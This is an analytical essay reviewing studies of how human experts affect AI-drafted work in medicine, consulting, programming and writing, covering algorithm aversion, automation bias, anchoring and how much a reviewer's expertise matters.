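Reviewers may lower the quality of strong models' output for two reasons. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm's advice even when one knows it is more accurate. About three quarters of studies on the subject have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained people. The other is deskilling, in which physicians who rely on AI lose practice. Researchers have already observed this among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. Deskilling would make review less useful over time, because reviewers would lose the knowledge they need to spot errors.

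They also draw a parallel with chess, where by 2017 programs alone had surpassed the best teams of people and programs. The parallel is only partial, because a chess player and a program have the same information, whereas a physician may notice that a patient is in more pain than the notes suggest.

According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary for clinicians, Emanuel's team dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But the case the team makes in its essay also relies on an outdated model, GPT-4.

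There is some justification for treating old models' wins and losses against physicians differently. If an old model beat physicians, a newer one probably would too, but an old model's loss is weak evidence about newer models. This reasoning applies only to comparisons between AI and physicians. Results with older systems may not show how much physicians would change the output of a model they have learned to trust. The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

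Three of the four have commercial interests that bear on the subject. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary-care company that could benefit if regulators stopped requiring a human supervisor. Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile commentary in The Medical Republic, says that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with a healthcare portfolio. These interests are a reason to look closely at which studies the four set aside, though they don't make the argument wrong.

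Physicians have mostly replied with considerations other than accuracy. John Whyte, chief executive of the AMA, told Owens that physicians have to be in the loop, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Patients' wishes are a good reason to keep physicians involved, but they do not show that physicians make the AI's decisions more accurate.

*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* raises the stronger objection that doing well on measurable steps, such as ordering the right test, does not guarantee that patients get better. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI system that advised clinicians improved their records of diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed about as often as without it. This is a good reason to measure patients' health directly, but it does not count against autonomous AI in particular, because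 the trial tested clinicians with AI, the arrangement Emanuel's team expects to disappoint.

### Where a model is ahead of physicians

Some of the best evidence that a model can outperform doctors comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers tested OpenAI's o1 models, which newer models have since replaced, on several sets of written cases and on real patients from a Boston emergency department. For 76 of those patients, o1 and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) each listed likely diagnoses at three points: on arrival, after an emergency physician had seen the patient, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told which were the model's, and they could seldom tell.

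On arrival, o1 identified the right diagnosis or something very close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the two physicians. By admission, those figures had risen to 82%, 79% and 70%. The model's lead over the better physician shrank from 12 points to under 3 as more information became available. A physician reviewing the model's diagnosis on admission might be only slightly less accurate than the model, and might also have seen and heard the patient, which o1 had not. On the written cases, an earlier version of the model was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses that would be most dangerous to miss, which are the ones a safety reviewer would care about most.

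Another result shows how hard it is for a weaker judge to correct a stronger one. On 70 difficult published cases, the o1 version gave a better list of diagnoses than GPT-4 on 17, a worse one on 5 and an equally good one on 48. GPT-4 could therefore have improved the list on 5 cases, as a weaker physician might, but a reviewer with its abilities would have had to pick those 5 out of the 22 on which the models differed in quality. Replacing the o1 version's list on a random selection of the 22 would have tended to make more lists worse than better.

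However, nobody reviewed o1's answers, so Brodeur and colleagues don't show that physicians would have made the model's lists worse. They do show that models can do better than physicians on this kind of task, which critics of review need to be true. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the AI professor Gustavo Carneiro pointed out that the emergency department test involved second opinions, not live decisions about patients. Brodeur's team also calls for trials in real care.

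### Whether reviewers edit because a machine wrote the text

If algorithm aversion leads people to override good advice, it may also lead them to rewrite good text. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* partly tests this with an experiment in which researchers edited abstracts for a hypothetical conference while software logged their keystrokes. Some abstracts came from human authors and others from a model, and only some editors were told which kind they had. Other researchers then decided whether to accept the edited versions, without knowing where they came from.

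*Accepted with Minor Revisions* reports that AI-written abstracts received fewer edits than human-written ones only when the editors did not know the source. Editors who knew the source edited both kinds about equally, mainly because they changed human-written abstracts less than the other editors did. Knowing that a person wrote the text seems to have discouraged changes, with no similar effect for AI-written text. In one example, from a paper about 3D modelling, the human-written abstract received 300 units of change from an editor who did not know its source and 100 from one who did. The figures for the AI-written version were 99 and 120.

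This could help explain why reviewers make good drafts worse. If they decide how much to edit based on who wrote the text, they will not edit less as models improve, and more of their changes will fall on passages that were already right.

The experiment did not find that harm. When editors knew that abstracts were AI-written, careful stylistic edits improved the abstracts' chance of acceptance, and more editing was associated with more acceptance in general. Style is also easier to improve safely than a diagnosis is.

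Beliefs about the author also cannot explain the harmful edits in the g-AMIE trial, because those physicians did not know who had written the notes. A simpler explanation is that they changed diagnoses they disagreed with, and the AI was usually right in those cases.

### Work at which experts are still ahead

The case against review applies only where the model is better than the reviewer, and experts still seem to be better at some work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them. Models were then tested on picking which of two proposals a researcher had preferred. On 92 pairs, other researchers' scores matched that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched it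 60% of the time, and the others did about as well as chance.

Newer models have not closed the gap. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored close to chance. Models have improved greatly at mathematics and programming, but that progress has evidently not carried over to this kind of judgement, or at least not to predicting researchers' judgements.

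That qualification matters because the test counts whatever a human researcher preferred as the right answer, which gives human judges an advantage. Baig and colleagues also kept only the pairs on which agreement was most likely. The researcher had to feel strongly confident after discussing the proposals with a colleague, and had to score them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before the discussion and without those filters, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. On an ordinary pair of proposals, one expert's opinion barely predicts another's, so a revision that pleases one expert could easily seem worse to another.

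The researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Some of the models' weakness looks fixable. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although their instructions warned against this. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether models can come up with good research plans, which is closer to drafting. It compares more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote from the literature available in 2025, with papers that scientists in the same four fields published in 2026. Experts who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals lower. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests that those ideas were weak rather than overlooked. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because researchers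 had already selected and carried out the ideas in the published papers.

The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest short in how likely experts thought they were to succeed. An expert could therefore still add a lot to such a draft, but only by recognising that a well-written plan is going to fail. That is much harder than the editing that improved the finance answers and the fiction.

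## The case that reviewers accept too much

Other critics worry more that experts will approve bad drafts than that they will spoil good ones. They argue that reviewers let through errors they would have avoided if they had done the work alone, so review reassures people without correcting the output.

A reviewer who accepts every draft has a correction rate of 0 and a preservation rate of 1, so the final output is exactly as accurate as the AI's drafts. The review takes time, but the harm comes from people relying on a check that isn't happening. A hospital that believes a doctor has checked every note may drop other safeguards, and a patient may get a worse answer than the same doctor would have given without the AI.

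### Why people accept wrong drafts

Researchers studying aviation first described automation bias, which leads people to disregard information that contradicts an automated recommendation. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, describes it as a way of saving mental effort. It quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have. People may then follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

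The bias is older than chatbots. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a false computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

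Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Reviewing encourages it because reviewers normally start from the model's version. A colleague's draft could have the same effect, so anchoring doesn't require any special trust in machines.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether it matters if people see an AI's suggestion before or after making their own diagnosis of a skin condition from photographs. In one experiment, 623 members of the public decided whether a mark was a melanoma or a mole. In another, 153 primary care physicians each typed in up to three possible diagnoses. The suggestions came from an image-recognition system that was right about 80% of the time. Some participants answered before seeing the suggestion, while others saw it first and then reconsidered with it hidden.

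Final accuracy was about the same whether or not the AI's suggestion came first. Xu and colleagues nevertheless see signs of anchoring in the share of participants who were never right when the AI was wrong. Among physicians who received explanations from a language model, that share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion came first. This is weak evidence because the study spread 153 physicians over eight conditions, so 19 points is about four people. The measure also counts physicians who did not know the answer. Without AI, physicians' first diagnoses were right only 11.5% of the time, and anyone with that accuracy would miss two cases in a row 78% of the time.

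Fluent writing may also make people think a draft is accurate. A person who writes clearly about a disease often understands it, but a language model can write just as clearly when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Xu and colleagues came close, because all the predictions came from the same system and only the explanations varied. The table shows how many percentage points the public's accuracy changed after they saw the AI's prediction.

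| What came with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI's confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of the image | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Explanation by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The language model's explanations helped most when the prediction was right and hurt most when it was wrong. The extra harm compared with showing the prediction alone was only just statistically significant. In one case, the system had mistaken an unusual mole for a melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, so a reader without medical training had little reason to object. Heat maps and similar images had smaller effects in the same direction, which suggests that fluency only partly accounts for the result.

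The physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), Xu says that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced people it may become part of the evidence. Medical students did defer to the AI more than physicians on the same task. But the physicians' accuracy started at 11.5% and could not fall much, so the experiment hardly tested their resistance to bad advice.

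Accepting some errors can be reasonable because checking takes time. Suppose that 5% of drafts contain an error and that a thorough check takes 20 minutes and catches half of the errors. A reviewer would spend more than 13 hours checking for every error found. If only 1% of drafts contained an error, it would take about 67 hours. That may be worthwhile to prevent a fatal dose but not to fix a clumsy slide. But an error usually harms someone other than the reviewer, so reviewers have a reason to check less than they should.

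### Physicians trained in AI literacy

If people accept errors because they don't understand the limits of language models, training should help. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course. It covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

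In the trial, which ran from June to August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional references and, if they wished, read ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers offered a random half the unmodified recommendations and offered the other 22 physicians a version with errors planted in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

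Physicians with unmodified advice averaged 84.9%, and those with partly flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1% with partly flawed advice.

If the whole drop in accuracy came from the three flawed cases, the second group's first-choice diagnosis was right in about 62% of them. So the physicians avoided most of the planted errors, though some did so by never opening ChatGPT's advice. An error rate of more than a third is still poor for people who are supposed to catch mistakes.

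The training did not prevent overreliance. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so some of the gap may come from good advice that the second group did not receive rather than from right answers that its members abandoned.

### Too much trust and too little at one consultancy

An experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, did include people working without AI. It found that consultants relied too much on AI in one task and showed signs of relying on it too little in another. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, *Organization Science*, March 2026) reports on 758 of the firm's consultants, who took part in 2023. They were randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short training session.

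Of these consultants, 385 developed a new shoe, from the first ideas to a press release, a task GPT-4 was good at. Graders gave an average of 4.4 out of 10 to consultants without GPT-4, 5.7 to those with it and 5.9 to those who also had training. Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023) found, in BCG's own account of the experiment, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, that each 10% departure from GPT-4's draft was associated with a fall of about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking.

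Editing may not have caused all of that fall, because consultants chose how much to edit, and those who received a poor draft had more reason to rewrite it. As a group, the consultants who used GPT-4 also produced ideas that were 41% less diverse than those of the others, and editing did little to restore the variety.

The other 373 consultants had to tell a clothing company's chief executive which of three brands to invest in. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete and interviews that contained a crucial detail. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. The model handled the figures correctly but missed the detail in the interviews, according to Harvard Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

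| Group | Right answer | Average time | Coherence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

This study gives the clearest evidence here that experts accept errors they would have avoided alone. GPT-4's first answer was wrong, so the share of consultants in each GPT-4 group who answered correctly is roughly the share who corrected it. Both are well below the rate for similar consultants who worked without GPT-4, and experiments on catching errors have found a similar drop. Most consultants who used GPT-4 still reached the right answer, but about 14 to 25 in every 100 went wrong because they had GPT-4.

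The consultants who used GPT-4 also finished sooner, although the firm's incentives rewarded quality rather than speed. The fastest group was the least accurate, as one would expect if people saved time by not checking the model's output.

The graders who scored coherence did not know which brand was right. They rated the recommendations of consultants with GPT-4 as clearer and more persuasive, even among wrong answers, where the difference was between 1.4 and 1.8 points. A manager checking the consultants' work would therefore probably have found the errors harder to spot.

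The training for this task included an example of GPT-4 reasoning badly and a warning not to rely on it heavily. Trained consultants still did worse than untrained ones, although chance could explain the difference (*p* = 0.08). Candelon and colleagues wonder whether the training made people overconfident. Many participants told them that they had found GPT-4's justifications very convincing. Challenging the model might not have helped, since in a related study it tended to produce more persuasive arguments for its answers when consultants challenged them.

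Candelon and colleagues write that people seemed to mistrust the technology where it was valuable and trust it too much where it was not competent. Different people did the two tasks, so the experiment does not show the same consultant making both mistakes. Still, general advice about trust is of little use, because telling everyone to trust GPT-4 less would have helped with the brands and probably made the shoe proposals worse.

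The consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4. Several generations of stronger models, including reasoning models, have come out since, and a current one could probably solve the brand case from the files alone. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that a new model may bring any task within AI's abilities. The size of the loss on that case is therefore a poor guide to present-day work, but noticing a convincing mistake is still a problem.

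### Signs of overreliance during a chat

In the trial with physicians and the BCG experiment, researchers inferred overreliance from people's final answers. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it while people were still working. Their 77 participants, recruited from two universities, used a GPT-4 chatbot instructed to give plausible false information and justify it. The participants ranked survival equipment for the moon and the desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers used a browser extension to record clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses, and compared this behaviour with how far the planted errors had affected participants' answers.

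On the trip plan, people who relied heavily on the chatbot copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while lighter users did so one to three times. Lighter users sometimes edited what they had pasted and tended to read the task carefully before starting. When ranking equipment, they looked at the chatbot's answer and then finished the list on their own, while heavy users went back to it for each item. On the article summary, heavy users scrolled to prominent parts of the page and pasted long passages, while lighter users made small changes in specific places.

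More surprisingly, some heavy users paused for a long time and questioned the chatbot but still accepted its wrong answer, perhaps because they took their doubts to the same chatbot that had made the mistake.

These signs are tentative. Each appeared in only one or two of the three tasks, and the pattern of hesitation was based on nine people. Of the 54 groups of similar behaviour that passed the researchers' reliability checks, 36 had no significant link with either high or low overreliance. Most participants were young, and they were not reviewing work in a field they knew well.

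Another difficulty is that the same behaviour can be sensible or careless. In Liu's study, frequent copying was a sign of being misled, but BCG's consultants did best on the shoe task when they copied GPT-4's text. Software that monitors reviewers could detect that someone is not checking a draft, but it would also need to estimate whether the draft is wrong.

### How correcting a system affects trust in it

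Reviewers' trust may change as they work, partly because of the corrections they make. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, had 107 online workers review a simulated system that marked human faces in photographs and whose accuracy stayed at 80%. Some participants only said whether each result was right, while others also corrected mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones around faces.

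Participants who made corrections had a more negative view of how the system's accuracy had changed. Telling participants that the system was learning from their feedback made no difference. Honeycutt and colleagues think people remember errors better after spending time fixing them. They also conclude that giving corrections lowers trust, but this depends largely on an earlier version of the experiment. In the expanded version, the two groups did not differ significantly in their trust ratings or their estimates of the system's accuracy.

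The researchers then repeated the design with a program that sorted textbook passages into computer science or history and highlighted the words behind each decision. Some participants could change which words mattered most, a choice with no single right answer. This feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Participants in every group thought the program was improving, although its accuracy was again constant. With the face detector, by contrast, people's estimates of accuracy had fallen from the first round to the last.

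Editing prose is more like choosing important words than finding faces. If these results apply to language models, people who edit a model's style may gradually trust it more without good reason, and people who correct its factual errors may trust it less. This is a guess, since the experiments used neither chatbots nor expert reviewers.

### When accepting more is right

Accepting most of a model's output is correct when the model is usually right. In Xu's dermatology experiment, members of the public relied too much on the AI when it was wrong, and its wrong predictions lowered their accuracy by up to 21 points. But they relied on it too little overall. The AI was right on 83% of the images, while the participants were right on 70% before they saw its predictions and 76% afterwards, so they would have done better to accept every prediction.

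The language model's explanations misled reviewers more than anything else, but also produced the largest gain in accuracy. On these figures, adding such an explanation to a prediction improves accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. Removing the explanations to prevent overreliance would have made the average diagnosis worse.

Experiments can also exaggerate the harm done by accepting a model's output, because they expose reviewers to so many errors. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of one group's cases, and the researchers at BCG chose a case that GPT-4 would get wrong. If ChatGPT had been wrong in 5% of the physicians' cases instead of 50%, the same behaviour would have lowered their average score by about 1.4 points instead of 14. The loss might be somewhat larger than that, because people probably pay less attention when errors are rare. Even a small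 average loss can include a fatal mistake.

Two reviewers can have the same acceptance rate but catch very different numbers of errors. Suppose that 10 of 100 drafts are wrong and each reviewer accepts 90. One may have rejected the 10 wrong drafts, while the other may have rejected 10 good drafts and accepted all the wrong ones.

A study can separate justified acceptance from overreliance only if it reports results separately for right and wrong model answers. Showing that reviewers accept errors they would have avoided alone also requires establishing how they would have answered without the model. A study can do this by recording reviewers' answers before they see the model's, as the knee MRI study did, or by including a comparable group who work unaided.

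Xu and colleagues made both measurements. The BCG experiment had an unaided group, but its brand case cannot show what consultants would have gained from accepting correct GPT-4 answers to similar cases. Qazi and colleagues did not measure unaided accuracy, and the mammogram figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided readings.

Some evidence against overreliance has the same weakness. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot used in real consultations. The researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes whether PreA had assisted the consultation, and did little better than chance. They take this as compelling evidence that the physicians did not directly adopt its output. But the notes could also have looked alike because PreA's assessments matched what the physicians would have written anyway.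 The comparison does not show what happened when PreA was wrong.

Measuring unaided performance is harder when the work is a long text, because a physician who writes a complete note before seeing the model's draft saves no time. To save time, researchers could plant errors in a few drafts and ask a second group of experts only about the points those errors concern, such as the correct dose of a drug, without showing them the drafts.

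## How much the reviewer's knowledge of the subject matters

People who disagree about expert review are often picturing different reviewers. The finance professionals, engineers and writers who improved drafts knew about as much about the subject as the people who graded the results. Several studies suggest that reviewers who know much less than the graders add little to a model's work or make it worse. But most of those studies measured how much a model helps people with different levels of knowledge. That is a poor guide to how much people improve the model's output, because the people who gain the most from a model can also do the most harm to its output.

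### Three ways a gap can do harm

A reviewer who doesn't know the subject may miss errors, such as a note that recommends the wrong drug. In *IntelliExplain* (2024), people who don't program for a living tried to correct code from a chatbot, and their corrections were often inaccurate because they had trouble finding the mistakes. In *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025), programming students had to decide whether ChatGPT's comments on a piece of code were correct. They struggled unless both the comments and the code were simple, and some were convinced by faults that ChatGPT had wrongly pointed out. Many of those who judged correctly had run the code to check. Testing can make up for missing knowledge when the output is code, but a legal opinion can't be tested this way.

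Reviewers can also replace correct specialist content with something that sounds more ordinary. Suppose a model drafts an English supply contract that says "time is of the essence" for delivery. A general editor might take that for a cliché and write "the supplier will deliver promptly". But the original phrase lets the buyer end the contract if delivery is late, and the new one probably doesn't. Missed errors lower the correction rate, *c*, while changes like this lower the preservation rate, *p*.

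When a model makes the revisions, a reviewer's comment can be too vague to act on. "The section on risk feels thin" may be true, but the model has to guess which risk is missing, whereas a specialist would name it. *Substance Beats Style* (2024) found a similar problem in prompts that beginning students wrote for a coding model. The prompts failed because they left out information, and better wording would have done little to help. The students wrote them in early 2023 for a model that is now very old, and a current one could fill in more of the missing general knowledge, but it still couldn't supply a fact that only the reviewer has.

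### Three reviewers of the same drafts

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a specialist in the subject, someone from a neighbouring profession and an outsider each review 1,000 of its drafts. The rates in the table are invented. The net change is the number of drafts fixed minus the number spoiled.

| Reviewer | *c* | *p* | Wrong drafts fixed, of 200 | Right drafts spoiled, of 800 | Net change in accuracy | Break-even accuracy |
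|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.6 | 0.97 | 120 | 24 | +9.6 points | 95% |
| Neighbouring professional | 0.3 | 0.93 | 60 | 56 | +0.4 points | 81% |
| Outsider | 0.1 | 0.90 | 20 | 80 | −6 points | 50% |

The professional from a neighbouring field fixes or spoils 116 drafts, but overall accuracy barely changes. A manager who saw all those changes might think the review was working well.

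The outsider leaves 90% of the right drafts alone and spoils the other 10%. There are four right drafts for every wrong one, so spoiling a tenth of the right drafts loses four times as many as fixing a tenth of the wrong ones would gain.

If the model were right 95% of the time and the reviewers' rates stayed the same, even the specialist would raise accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, so a reviewer must know more about the subject to improve a better model's output.

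### The "GenAI wall" at IG Group

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at IG Group, a British online trading company. The experiment compared three groups of employees who differed in how close their usual work was to a given job. The paper defines the "GenAI wall" as the point where generative AI can no longer meaningfully narrow the gap between people who do a job and people from other occupations.

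*Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers asked 78 people to each outline and then write an article for IG's website. Twelve were web analysts, who write such articles regularly, 26 were marketing specialists, and 40 were technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists. The outlines were to cover the article's structure, keywords and main points. The researchers gave a random selection of participants IG's own AI tools for both tasks, and IG executives graded the results from 1 to 5.

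| Group | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

AI closed the gaps between the groups in outlining. The marketing and technology specialists both gained about a point and did better with AI than the web analysts did without it. On the article itself, AI brought the marketing specialists level with the web analysts, but the technology specialists stayed half a point behind.

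AI seems to have made no real difference to the quality of the technology specialists' articles. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives their average score as 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without, while Rand gives 3.42 as the score with AI. One account may have swapped the two numbers, but they are nearly the same. Across all groups, AI cut the average time for writing an article from 87 minutes to 22.

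Vendraminelli's team interviewed participants to find out why the technology specialists lagged. Candelon and Bojinov (2026) explain in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* that these employees treated the article like technical documentation. They removed what they saw as "marketing spin", cut articles below the best length for search engines, and deleted calls to action, the lines that ask a reader to do something next. One data scientist removed large parts of the AI's text because they preferred "clear and direct" articles. Another admitted that they didn't fully understand the AI's suggestions and added "random stuff" to make the article sound more like marketing. In these cases, reviewers replaced specialist content with something more familiar to them.

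But Harvard Business Review reports that many technology specialists copied and pasted the AI's suggestions. Bojinov, one of the researchers, told the workplace publication Charter that people outside their own field perform "at the baseline of the model" and generally cannot improve on it.

If the technology specialists mostly copied the AI's text, its unedited articles would have scored about 3.4, and the other two groups improved them by half a point. If the technology specialists mostly made the text worse, the unedited articles would have scored higher than 3.4, perhaps as high as the marketing specialists' 3.9, in which case the marketing specialists did not improve them. The published accounts give no grade for the AI alone. The executives could have settled the question by also grading a few unedited articles.

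The samples are also small. If the researchers split the 12 web analysts evenly, the average of 3.96 comes from about six people. The comparison between marketing and technology specialists is more reliable because those groups were larger. The executives graded by the company's own criteria, but some of IG's customers may well share the data scientist's taste for short, direct articles.

Someone from another department can tell whether an outline's headings make sense, because an outline follows a template. Writing the article takes many small decisions about tone and emphasis that outsiders had no practice with. So the same person can have a small knowledge gap on one part of a document and a large one on the next.

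### Comments from student and teacher programmers

Evidence on written comments comes from competitive programming, where a program must pass a set of tests within time and memory limits. These tests are a better standard than graders who share the reviewers' tastes. *ELABORATION* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the help that a coding model gets from "student" and "teacher" programmers, but OpenAI's o1-mini model played both roles in place of people. As the student, it commented from its own knowledge, while as the teacher it could also use the researchers' notes on each problem, which included correct solutions.

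The comparison covered 12 models and included separate results for problems published after each model's training data ended, to rule out memorised answers. The models solved an average of 23.3% of those problems at the first attempt without comments, 26.4% with the student's comments and 32.6% with the teacher's.

The comments on one problem show where the difference came from. The task is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. The student told the model to set up the board and prepare functions that check whether a placement is legal. The teacher explained how to place the queens row by row, reject any square that shares a column or diagonal with an earlier queen, and return the board once all eight are in place. Both comments were correct, but only the teacher's explained how to check for conflicts, which models often failed to do.

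The simulated teacher starts with the answer, which a real expert would have to work out first. The 6-point difference between teacher and student is therefore a better measure of the effect of having the answer than of experience.

Working alone, o1-mini, the model that simulated the student, solved 59.3% of the new problems, while GPT-4o solved 38.7%. Yet o1-mini's comments raised GPT-4o's score only to 42%. It may have given weaker comments because it was playing a student. If it didn't, the result suggests that a reviewer can be much better at a task than the model that wrote the draft and still convey little of that ability in its comments.

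In a smaller study with real people, Yang and colleagues had five computer science graduate students comment on programs that GPT-4 Turbo had written for 300 new problems. The students could describe errors but not edit the code. Automatic feedback had already raised the share of correct programs from 33% to 38%, and the students' comments raised it to 62%.

Each problem ended as soon as a program passed all the tests, so the students could not spoil a correct one. The 24-point gain therefore came entirely from corrections, at a rate of about 39%. In ordinary review, nobody stops the reviewer once the draft is correct, so the reviewer can still introduce errors.

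By the paper's figures, the correction rate fell from about 70% on easy problems to 48% on middling ones and 23% on hard ones. The same five people commented throughout, and the share of errors they identified fell much less, from 78% on easy problems to 64% on hard ones. Much of the decline in corrections therefore probably came from hard programs having more faults to fix, or faults that GPT-4 Turbo couldn't repair even when someone pointed them out. A widening gap between what the reviewers knew and what the problems required may explain part of the decline too. The study had no real teachers, so it can't show whether people with more expertise would have done better.

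### Members of the public with medical questions

The gap is widest when people with no training use a model for expert work. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the underlying conditions and choose a course of action. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked.

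| Who answered | Identified relevant conditions | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Members of the public who used a model did no better than the control group at identifying conditions or deciding what to do. They scored about 60 percentage points lower than the model alone on identifying conditions and 12 points lower on deciding what to do.

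Many participants probably never saw a correct diagnosis, and few of the lost points can have come from people rejecting one they had seen. If every participant had seen the answer the model gave alone, they would have had to reject nearly two thirds of the correct ones to score as low as they did. Participants had to describe the case to the chatbot, and someone who doesn't know which symptoms matter may leave out the important one. Bean and colleagues also identify the way users interacted with the models as the difficulty.

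This makes the study weak evidence about reviewing finished drafts, but it does show that missing knowledge can do harm before there is a draft to review. It is unclear how much of the loss came from a lack of medical knowledge, because no doctors used the same chatbots for comparison. Merali's consultants and analysts also scored well below the strongest models working alone, even though they were doing familiar kinds of work.

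Bean and colleagues also found that results with simulated patients did not predict the failures of real participants. This is a reason to be cautious about the simulated programmers in *ELABORATION*, whose comments were probably more orderly than real students' comments.

### Gaining from a model without improving its output

Some evidence seems to point the other way, because people who know less often gain more from AI. In a 2024 experiment that preceded the one with consultants, Merali asked 300 professional translators to translate short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, either unaided or with one of 13 models. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute cut the time per task by 21.1% for less skilled translators and 4.9% for more skilled ones.

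That fourfold difference is in speed, not quality. Merali also defined skill by speed, counting translators as less skilled if they took longer than the median on a first task without AI. Some of them may have been slow because they were careful, and slow workers have more time to save. Grades rose by 0.25 points out of 7 for each tenfold increase in compute, but Merali does not report this increase for each skill group. The graders also did not mark the models' unedited translations.

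Better models raised the translators' grades, but in the later experiment they did not improve the grades of consultants, analysts and managers. Translators may have been better able to judge the model's output because they read both languages. It may also matter that a translator gets a complete draft by pasting in the text, while a consultant has to work out what to ask for.

Even if less skilled people do gain more in quality from working with AI, they may not improve what the model writes. Suppose the three invented reviewers, working alone, would be right 85%, 60% and 30% of the time, and the model's drafts are right 80% of the time. After reviewing the drafts, the specialist is right 89.6% of the time, the neighbouring professional 80.4% and the outsider 74%. The outsider has gained 44 points and the specialist less than 5, but the specialist improved the drafts by 9.6 points and the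 outsider made them worse by 6. Someone who compared only how people do with and without AI would conclude that outsiders are the best reviewers to pair with a model.

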